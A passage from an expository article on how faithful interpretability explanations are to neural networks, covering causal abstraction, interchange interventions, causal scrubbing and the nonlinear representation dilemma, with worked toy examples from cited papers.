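# Where Faithfulness Is Lost Between Levels of Description in AI Interpretability

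## What faithfulness between levels of description means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so even a model's developers often don't know how it performs a given task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because researchers can read every number, repeat any run exactly and alter it at any point, yet still not understand the system.

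An explanation restates the model's calculation in terms a person can follow. Faithfulness is how closely that restatement matches the way the model produces its output.

### Levels of description and the maps between them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the previous layer, and the vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. If a₀ is the input and aₗ is the set of activations at layer l, then aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where fₗ is the calculation that layer l performs. After the last layer, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats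 the process.

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Mary". We can describe how it does so at several levels, each with its own variables. At the level of weights and activations, the description is the full numerical record of the run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that this record is an exact explanation, in effect a proof that this input yields this output. However, it gives very little insight because it compresses nothing.

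One level up, the variables are features, which are directions in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "this name has already appeared twice". Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. An algorithm is a coarser description, such as "list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains". The next level is a description in words, written by a researcher or by the model itself, as in a chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer.

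A map is a rule that turns states at one level into states at another. A sparse autoencoder maps activations to features, and whoever labels the features maps them to words. An explanation in words usually rests on more than one map, and an error in any of them can carry into the explanation. There may also be no tidy description at the level a researcher chooses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare AI interpretability with neuroscience and advise treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. In one of their examples, researchers could still decode task variables from population activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons.

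### Observing a network and intervening on it

Reading an activation gives the weakest evidence about it. To do this, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from activations, such as whether the model will refuse a request. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work on models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require.

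An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Ablation effectively removes a component by replacing its output with zero or its average value. Patching copies in an activation, or part of one, from a run on another input. In the example above, a researcher could also run the model on a prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "John". They could then copy one activation from that run into the original. If the next-token probability shifts from "Mary" to "John", that activation has some influence on whom the model names as the recipient.

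Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to explain what each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, while a successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The intervention doesn't show whether other pathways could have the same effect, or whether the result would hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals). A claim about what the model would have produced for one particular prompt under a different activation is stronger still, and extending it to other inputs requires an explicit model of what stays fixed.

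Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads, which move information between token positions, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the ablated heads with the response of everything downstream.

### Plausibility, accuracy and truth

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Later work still relies on this distinction. The paper's worrying example is recidivism prediction, where a judge sees a model's prediction with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model computed it. Human ratings can't detect this problem, because anyone who could tell whether the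 explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Usefulness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the reasons for an answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

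Faithfulness also differs from predictive accuracy. An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful if it lays out the faulty steps that led the model there. Correctly predicting the model's outputs is more relevant, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi count that only as behavioral faithfulness. Their term for faithfulness to the intermediate steps is explanatory faithfulness. At each layer i, the explanation implies an intermediate state sᵢ, and it is faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to the model's own activation xᵢ for inputs drawn from a given distribution D.

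An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and present the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. Even if the model predicted every outcome and the explanation matched the model perfectly, that would not show that the model reaches those outcomes in the way the phenomenon does. For example, a network might predict an illness from a harmless correlate, and a flawless explanation of the network would correctly describe it as relying on that correlate.

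### Two programs that sort a list

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of faithfulness assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. Sorting programs are a counterexample. *The Agda Universal Algebra Library, Part 1* (2021), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, uses merge sort and quicksort to distinguish functions that agree on every input from functions that share an internal definition.

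Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, merge sort cuts it into the halves (3, 1) and (4, 2), sorts each half to get (1, 3) and (2, 4), and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item of the same list as a pivot, say the first, 3. It puts the smaller items (1, 2) before the pivot and the larger item (4) after it, then sorts each group the same way. Both programs output 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs match on every other list of numbers too.

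The two programs compute the same function by different procedures, and we can see the difference by overwriting the first group with (5, 6) partway through each run. In merge sort, the first group was the sorted half (1, 3), so the program merges (5, 6) with (2, 4) and outputs 2, 4, 5, 6. In quicksort, the first group was the pair below the pivot, and the program outputs 5, 6, 3, 4, which is not in order. Someone who explained the quicksort program as merge sort would predict every normal output correctly but get this one wrong.

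We partly choose how alike two procedures must be to count as the same. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places algorithms between programs and functions. On its account, two differently written merge sort programs implement the same algorithm because they are "essentially" the same, while a quicksort program implements a different one. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) studies many equivalence relations that could define "essentially". A very coarse relation is enough for some purposes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic account of human thought can be right about the problem people are solving even if the underlying mechanism only approximates that account, and that knowing which symbolic system a network approximates still helps explain the network's behavior.

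### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Fixing the model and the input does not settle which explanation is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that pick out the important parts of an input, which it calls features in a different sense from the one above. Sufficiency, an established measure, is how far the model's score falls when only the parts named in the explanation are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness, another established measure, is how far the score falls when those parts are deleted, so a large fall is good. The paper's toy model has four on/off inputs and a score of 20 when all four are on.

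| Inputs named | Score with only these kept | Fall (sufficiency, lower is better) | Score with these removed | Fall (comprehensiveness, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The explanation naming inputs 2 and 3 scores best on sufficiency, and the one naming inputs 3 and 4 scores best on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Another measure, infidelity, tests whether an explanation's importance scores predict the effect of perturbing the input. In the toy model, each perturbation switches off one input. The scores that predict these effects perfectly rank inputs 1 and 2 highest, but that pair comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with falls of 19 and 14.

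Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. It requires that whatever the explanation claims about the model be accurate, but leaves open what the claim is, which comparisons are relevant to it and how to combine their results. For example, a bare list of inputs could mean that these inputs are enough to produce the answer or that the answer depends on them, which are different claims.

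Their analysis covers only measures that feed a fixed model different inputs and compare its scores, so there is more room for disagreement once internal steps also count. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that each published an apparently valid mechanistic account of how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. The two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other.

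### The scope of a guarantee

Calling an explanation faithful means little unless the reader knows which quantities were compared, which inputs were covered and which interventions were allowed.

A test of faithfulness may compare outputs, activations or the steps of a procedure, and its result also depends on how it measures the difference. If a test checks only which token is most probable, an explanation can pass even though the probability of that token drops from 90 to 55 percent. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of measure explicit with a distance d and a tolerance ε. It requires that one can reconstruct each component's function from its explanation to within ε, as measured by d, so the choice of d determines which errors count.

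A claim of faithfulness needs to specify which inputs it covers, because a match on one distribution of text does not guarantee a match on another. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits (sets of connected components that researchers credit with a behavior) that held up on the test set but proved brittle when the inputs changed.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which interventions are considered. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish agreement on naturally occurring data, which is observational, from agreement on data that include interventions, which makes an explanation causally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness specifies the quantities and the inputs but doesn't mention interventions. Causal abstraction adds them by requiring a simple causal model and a detailed one to agree under corresponding interventions. In the sorting example, merge sort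 and quicksort produce the same outputs on all lists without interventions, but the match fails as soon as one intervention is included.

Errors arise when people read a guarantee as broader than it is. They may call a circuit "the circuit" for a behavior when ablating it has only been shown to change that behavior on a set of test prompts. They may also treat a label that predicts when a feature is active as a description of what the feature represents in the model. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the objection as "Validation is not identification". A good score shows that an explanation is consistent with the model, but a rival explanation might be just as consistent.

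In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5 percent used wording that could imply more than the method supports, or 47 percent under stricter coding. Language models annotated the claims, with some human checking, and a verb like "encodes" counted as a strong claim even where researchers use it loosely. The percentages therefore describe how a reader could interpret the claims, not whether the findings are sound.

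Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that eight used a validation score, wholly or partly, in place of the assumptions their causal claims needed. They chose the ten deliberately, so the proportion can't be used as an estimate for the field. In a follow-up on 30 papers, they found none with a dedicated section on such assumptions, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

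## Exact agreement under intervention in causal abstraction

In the sorting example, one intervention distinguished two programs whose outputs always matched. Causal abstraction turns such tests into a formal definition of agreement. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that such agreement with an interpretable model can provide "a gold standard kind of interpretability".

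### Causal models and the two maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we start from the inputs and apply the rules in order until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. Neural networks and algorithms with named steps both fit this definition. In a neural network, the activations are the variables and the layer calculations are the rules.

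Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Two maps connect them. The state map, τ, takes the full record of a run of L and returns a value for every variable in H. The intervention map, ω, takes an intervention on L and returns the corresponding intervention on H. Under the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use in *Causal Abstraction*, H and L agree exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

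τ(run of L under i) = run of H under ω(i).

To compute the left side, we make the change in the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. To compute the right side, we translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The two sides agree if they give the same value for every variable in H. If i only sets the inputs, the equation compares ordinary runs.

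Exact agreement also carries over from one level to the next. If features match activations exactly, and an algorithm matches the features exactly, chaining the two maps gives an exact match between the activations and the algorithm. This holds as long as the second comparison covers the feature interventions that correspond to the activation interventions in the first.

### Exact, constructive and distributed abstraction

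Researchers call a pair of maps that satisfies the equation an exact transformation. Lorenz and Tull describe this as perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature. It puts few limits on the maps, so a single variable in the algorithm could depend on the whole network.

A constructive abstraction also requires the network's variables to be sorted into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm. Any variables left over have no counterpart in the algorithm. Each group has its own map, which converts the values of the variables in the group into a value of the high-level variable. In an example that Lorenz and Tull take from earlier work, 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The simpler model splits the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether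 the petition passes, which takes at least 50 yes votes. Making 20 particular members of the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no corresponds to setting that group's count to 20, and the two models then give the same result.

Neurons rarely divide into such separate groups, because one neuron often helps to represent several things. A distributed abstraction therefore starts with an alignment map, an invertible transformation that expresses the activations in new variables, and then groups those variables instead of the neurons.

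*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) uses a tiny network to show why this helps. The network computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two neurons hold h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose we think h₁ carries p. We run the network on p = 0, q = 1 and patch in h₁ from a run on p = 1, q = 1. The output should become true, since p and q should now both count as 1. But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs false.

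The hypothesis fails because the network's weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, which mixes the two values. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Setting the first coordinate to 1 and then restoring the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is true, as predicted. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the choice of variables.

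In larger networks, researchers look for a suitable rotation with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced. The search starts with some rotation and adjusts it in small steps to improve agreement with the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that some alignment maps more flexible than rotations achieve near-perfect agreement even with randomly initialized networks. Lorenz and Tull find no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

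### The hierarchical equality task

The input to the hierarchical equality task is two pairs, and the answer is true if both pairs have equal members or both have unequal members, written (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is the truth value of x₁ = x₂, B₂ is the truth value of x₃ = x₄, and the output is true if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

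Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for this task. With inputs of 0 and 1, it works as follows. Two left units hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with any negative result replaced by zero, and two right units do the same for x₃ and x₄. The left units therefore hold (0, 0) if the left pair is equal, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if it isn't. Let l be the sum of the left units and r the sum of the right units. The later layers compute

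y = |l − r| − 0.99(l + r)

and the output counts as true if y is zero or less. (The paper prints the two 0.99 weights as positive, but the network solves the task only if they are negative, as in the larger version in *Causal Abstraction*.) The state map sets B₁ to true when the two left units hold the same value, and treats B₂ and the right units likewise.

To test whether the left units play the role of B₁, we take a base input whose left pair is equal and whose right pair is unequal. We then patch in the left units from a source input whose left pair is unequal.

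| Run | Left units | Right units | B₁ | B₂ | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | true | false | 0.01 | false |
| Source input (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | false | true | 0.01 | false |
| Base input with the source's left units | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | false | false | −1.98 | true |

In the algorithm, changing B₁ to false makes it equal to B₂, so the output should flip from false to true, and the network's output does flip this way. The source run also outputs false, so the patch can't have worked by copying the source run's answer.

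### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers call this kind of test an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. It is one graded measure of approximate abstraction, where agreement is imperfect.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger equality network by hand, for inputs of three shapes. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when patching one variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when patching both. Their code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree in every case. In a network trained on the task, the algorithm is not apparent from the weights, and researchers could not find it by grouping neurons. However, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a rotation that gave 100 percent accuracy.

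Lower scores need a baseline. If we draw the three shapes at random, a pair is equal a third of the time. The base and the source therefore have the same left relation in five ninths of tests, and in those the algorithm predicts no change. In a network that solves the task, patching a component with no influence on the output would still score about 56 percent.

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so even a perfect score does not establish exact agreement, which is defined over every variable in the algorithm. For example, if a network always outputs the same answer, any algorithm that always gives that answer scores 100 percent, whatever its intermediate steps.

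Interchange interventions also use only activations that some input produces. In the small equality network, suppose the right pair is unequal and we set the first left unit to 300 and the second to 0. The left units differ, so the state map still gives "left pair unequal", and the algorithm outputs true. But y is now 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, so the network outputs false. No input of zeros and ones produces an activation of 300, so no interchange intervention would reveal the mismatch. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat interchange abstraction as a separate, weaker notion than constructive abstraction.

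### When one high-level value hides different effects

The agreement breaks at 300 because the state map gives (1, 0) and (300, 0) the same label, although the rest of the network responds to them differently. Exact agreement requires that if any two of the low-level interventions it covers map to the same high-level one, their effects also look the same at the high level. Otherwise the algorithm makes one prediction for two different results and is wrong about at least one of them.

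Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this requirement the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. The petition example meets it because any 20 yes votes in a group add the same amount to the total.

Exact agreement under intervention fails for total cholesterol. Researchers believe that one type of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk of heart disease and that another, HDL, lowers it. In Xia and Bareinboim's toy model, each type is either 0 or 1, and total cholesterol is their sum. The risk of heart disease is 0.9 when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, but 0.1 when the values are swapped. The total is 1 in both cases, so setting total cholesterol to 1 does not determine the risk. Studying total cholesterol more carefully wouldn't help, because the sum doesn't show which type is present.

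Any compressed description runs the same risk. Xia and Bareinboim note that dimensionality reduction loses information by definition, and that it violates the condition whenever the lost information affects something downstream. They add that people usually assume the condition holds because they seldom know the true low-level model well enough to check. We do have the low-level model for a neural network, but usually far too many activations share each label to compare them all.

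### Projected abstractions

Lossy descriptions can still be useful, so Xia and Bareinboim keep them and change what a high-level intervention means. In a projected abstraction, setting a high-level variable to a value means picking at random among the low-level interventions that map to that value, weighted by how often each one occurs given the variables that influence it. In the cholesterol model, the two mixes with a total of 1 are equally common, so the risk at that total is 0.5.

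In their main example, two insurance companies offer three plans, two cheap and one expensive. Claims are approved 90 percent of the time under one cheap plan and 10 percent under the other. The first company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. The approval rate for cheap plans is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. If the first company has 70 percent of the customers, the overall rate for cheap plans is 0.596.

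Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built in this way gives consistent answers to every question its variables can express, including what we would observe, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The high-level model sometimes needs extra causal links to do this. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the model records only whether the plan is "cheap" or "expensive", it needs a direct link from company to approval, because the company now helps predict which cheap plan the customer has. In an experiment with images of colored digits, a model without the extra link failed to learn the right answer, while the error of a model with the link fell as the data grew.

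The drawback is that an average replaces the individual mechanisms. Neither plan has an approval rate of 74 percent, and that figure would change if the company's mix of sales changed, even if both plans stayed the same. Another of the paper's experiments generated convincing images from a representation as small as one bit, but it sampled the missing details, so the images are not reconstructions of particular originals. Applied to a neural network, a projected abstraction could be right about the average effect of setting a high-level variable and wrong about every individual run.

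### How causal scrubbing differs

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the same kind of hypothesis with different replacements. An interchange intervention typically changes one of the algorithm's variables, and researchers check whether the network's output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they make only replacements that should leave the algorithm's variables unchanged, and check that the network's performance stays the same. For example, they could replace left units holding (1, 0) with left units holding (0, 1), since the left pair is unequal either way. This directly tests the invariance condition, but only for activations that the network produces.

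Causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. Suppose someone proposes that the left units and the right units each carry the whole input, and that the output takes the left pair from the right units and the right pair from the left units. This is backwards, but causal scrubbing can't detect the mistake because it only permits replacements from an input with the same four values. That is the same input, so the replacement changes nothing.

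An interchange intervention does detect it. We take the base input (0, 0, 1, 0) and patch in the left units from the source input (1, 0, 1, 0). Under the backwards hypothesis, the output would be false, because it would combine the base's left pair, which is equal, with the source's right pair, which is unequal, but the network outputs true.

In other cases causal scrubbing is the stricter test. Suppose component A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output. If we patch B and C from two other runs, the output depends on at most two inputs. Causal scrubbing gives each path from input to output its own copy of the activations, so B can send one value to C and a different one to the output, and the output can depend on three inputs. A hypothesis that fails only on such three-input combinations would pass the usual interchange interventions but fail causal scrubbing. This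 stricter test can require computation that grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The two methods also score errors differently. Causal scrubbing compares average performance, so an error that helps on some inputs can cancel one that hurts on others. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each test as right or wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues express causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction, so the methods disagree because they use different interventions and comparisons, not because they rest on rival theories of explanation.

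### What exact agreement supports

When an algorithm and a network agree exactly, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every covered intervention. We can also use it to control the network, setting one of the algorithm's variables there without disturbing the others. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, adds that an algorithm can be called a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment. "This network implements the equality algorithm" is therefore shorthand for a claim about one alignment, one set of inputs and one set of interventions.

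Exact agreement does not settle what the matching activations represent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They reached 100 percent accuracy with an algorithm that has a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but the activations matched to that variable encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Accuracy was the same for the equality network, but there they could not break the matching activations down into the separate items, which supports the stronger claim that the network represents equality itself.

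Agreement also does not guarantee a good explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that stores whether the left pair is equal, stores the answer to the whole task, and outputs that answer. An invertible map turns this circuit into the equality algorithm, because the two stored values together determine whether the right pair is equal. However, to make the circuit behave as if the left pair were unequal, we have to change the stored value for that pair and also rewrite the rule for the stored answer, so that it gives whether the right pair is unequal. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is deeply explanatory.

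Geiger, Harding and Icard are most cautious about new inputs and further training. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by using the equality algorithm should also manage with up and down arrows, but a network's matching variable might exist only on the inputs researchers used to find it. There is some evidence that these variables can be useful more widely. In work they cite by Huang and colleagues (2025), variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this will work reliably only if the map picks out variables native to the way the network works.

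## Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search restricts the alignment map to rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if a network meets five conditions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an invertible map under which the network matches the algorithm on every intervention that uses only values the inputs can produce. Under those conditions, the existence of a match is not evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

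### The five premises

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It is also true of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. The paper proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has this property with probability 1 when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding.
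3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it. In theory a language model may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. We can give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the order of the calculation, and still have a neuron to spare in every layer.
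5. The network solves the task, with the right answer for every input.

These premises can fail. The small equality network described earlier loses information, because its left units hold (0, 0) whether the left pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1. An algorithm that stores a copy of x₁ and computes the answer from that copy and the other three inputs therefore doesn't fit the network. For the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), changing the copy to 1 should make the answer true, while leaving it at 0 should keep the answer false. The source inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) supply those two values of x₁, but they produce identical activations in the first layer and every later one, so every alignment map gives the same result for both.

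### How the construction works

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because there are only countably many inputs but a real number can take uncountably many values, the map can re-encode a layer's activations so that each new variable alone encodes the whole input and any earlier interventions. We can then compute any variable in the algorithm from any one of these new variables.

Patching produces a mixture in which one variable holds the source input's code and the others hold the base input's code. If no ordinary run produces this mixture, we are free to choose which activations the map turns it back into. We choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist because every output is reachable. Slightly different activations lead to the same answer, so we can use a new set for each mixture, which keeps the map invertible.

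For example, an equality network that keeps all its inputs distinct might get the base input (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source input (1, 1, 0, 0). If the patched variable stands for "the left pair is equal", patching should change nothing, because the left pair is equal in both inputs. We therefore choose activations that lead to "false", the answer for the base input. If the variable instead stands for a copy of x₁, the algorithm should answer as it would for (1, 0, 1, 0), so we choose activations that lead to "true". We use the same network in both cases and change only the answers written into the map.

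Without an intervention, applying the map and then undoing it leaves the activations unchanged, so the map can't correct a wrong answer. The network therefore has to solve the task already.

### Experiments with three kinds of map

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so the paper also reports experiments with trained maps of increasing flexibility, measuring their interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so researchers can patch only whole neurons. A linear map rotates or reflects the activations, as in distributed alignment search. A nonlinear map passes them through a second, exactly reversible neural network, and adding layers to that network makes the map more flexible.

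The first experiments used the equality task, with a network of three 16-neuron layers that gets over 99 percent of answers right. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fit much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network has merged the two equalities by that point. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights, where always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent.

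An algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small for the lookup table it needed. When trained on 1,000 examples, the nonlinear map scored over 99 percent on those examples, but with the usual 1.28 million it did not get above 55 percent even on its training data. The network had not discarded the first item, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs gave the same activations. But some inputs with the same two equalities had activations so close together that they are hard to tell apart.

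The paper then used the task of working out whether Mary or John receives the drink. The algorithm records in its one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person. The test compares only the two names, so guessing would be right about half the time. The paper tested four language models from Pythia, a family of openly available models with saved copies from throughout training. The four have between 31 million and 410 million parameters (weights), and only the two largest learn the task.

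Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, although less accurately with the two smallest once those models were fully trained. Before any training, the maps were 100 percent accurate at every model size. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every step tested. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

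The theorem doesn't apply to the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. Their scores show that interchange intervention accuracy is a flawed measure, because it can reach 100 percent on a network that hasn't learned any algorithm for the task.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but with no limit on the maps, they can match a network to almost any algorithm. The paper calls this the nonlinear representation dilemma and offers no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same problem arose with probes, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Researchers proposed penalizing complex probes and checking for memorization, but never agreed on a solution.

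It is unclear how much linear maps miss in practice. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's size. A linear map can't separate the two. But Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly.

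### Whether the match survives new inputs

One objection to the theorem is that its map is a lookup table, so it doesn't help with inputs outside the table. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* accepts this and describes the construction as extreme overfitting. In a further experiment on the Pythia models, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set, so it did not provide a general way to set "who is the giver" in the model.

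This reply works against the theorem's own map, but only partly against the trained maps. The scores of 80 and 100 percent on untrained networks also came from examples that the maps had not seen in training, but these were of the same kind as the training examples, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the claim about the algorithm, as new names do.

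Reversible networks learned accurate maps for the algorithms based on equality and for the indirect object task, but not for the algorithm that copies the first item. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore understate the problem when they write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the required maps.

### Arguments for restricting the maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't cover them, because a rotation can't store a separate answer for every combination of inputs. The Pythia results also support this restriction, since accuracy with linear maps stayed low until the model had learned the task. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. Linear maps can also produce false matches in trained networks. And if a method assumes that a network encodes its variables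 linearly, a good score can't show that the assumption is true.

Philosophers of computation faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the view that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map the system's states onto the computation's steps. They argued that almost anything would implement any computation if there were no limits on the mapping. David Chalmers replied that a computation's states have parts, and that a system that implements the computation must have corresponding parts with the same causal relations between them.

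Geiger, Harding and Icard see the new theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument. Its maps pick out separate variables, and the match holds under intervention, so Chalmers's requirements don't obviously exclude them. Geiger and colleagues discuss two further restrictions from the philosophical literature. We could accept only "natural" parts of a system as variables, but we would need a standard of naturalness, which causal abstraction doesn't provide. We could also work out what the network's internal states represent and reject any map that conflicts with this. But on many accounts, what a state represents depends on its causal role, which the map was supposed to identify.

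They nevertheless count every such match as an implementation, because the map would in principle let us control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But to build the map, we must already know which activations lead to which answers, and with that knowledge we could produce any answer we wanted without the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would instead restrict maps according to what an explanation is for. If we want it to predict behavior on new inputs, a lookup table isn't enough. This is a better argument than the appeal to control because it leads to a test that bad maps can fail. But it doesn't tell us beforehand which maps will pass, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary with the task and the kind of system.

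### Many explanations that pass one test

Restricting the maps would still leave more than one explanation. Using networks small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, fixed the network, the behavior and the standard of success, and counted the explanations that met that standard. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes "exactly one of p and q is on". The algorithms "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p" both compute this, but through different intermediate steps.

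The researchers first tried to match the steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons, without rotating or otherwise transforming the activations. Both algorithms reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 perfect matches in total. The researchers then worked in the other direction, deleting parts of the network to find every circuit that could still do the task alone. They found 85 circuits, which had an average of 536 consistent readings each as a set of logic gates.

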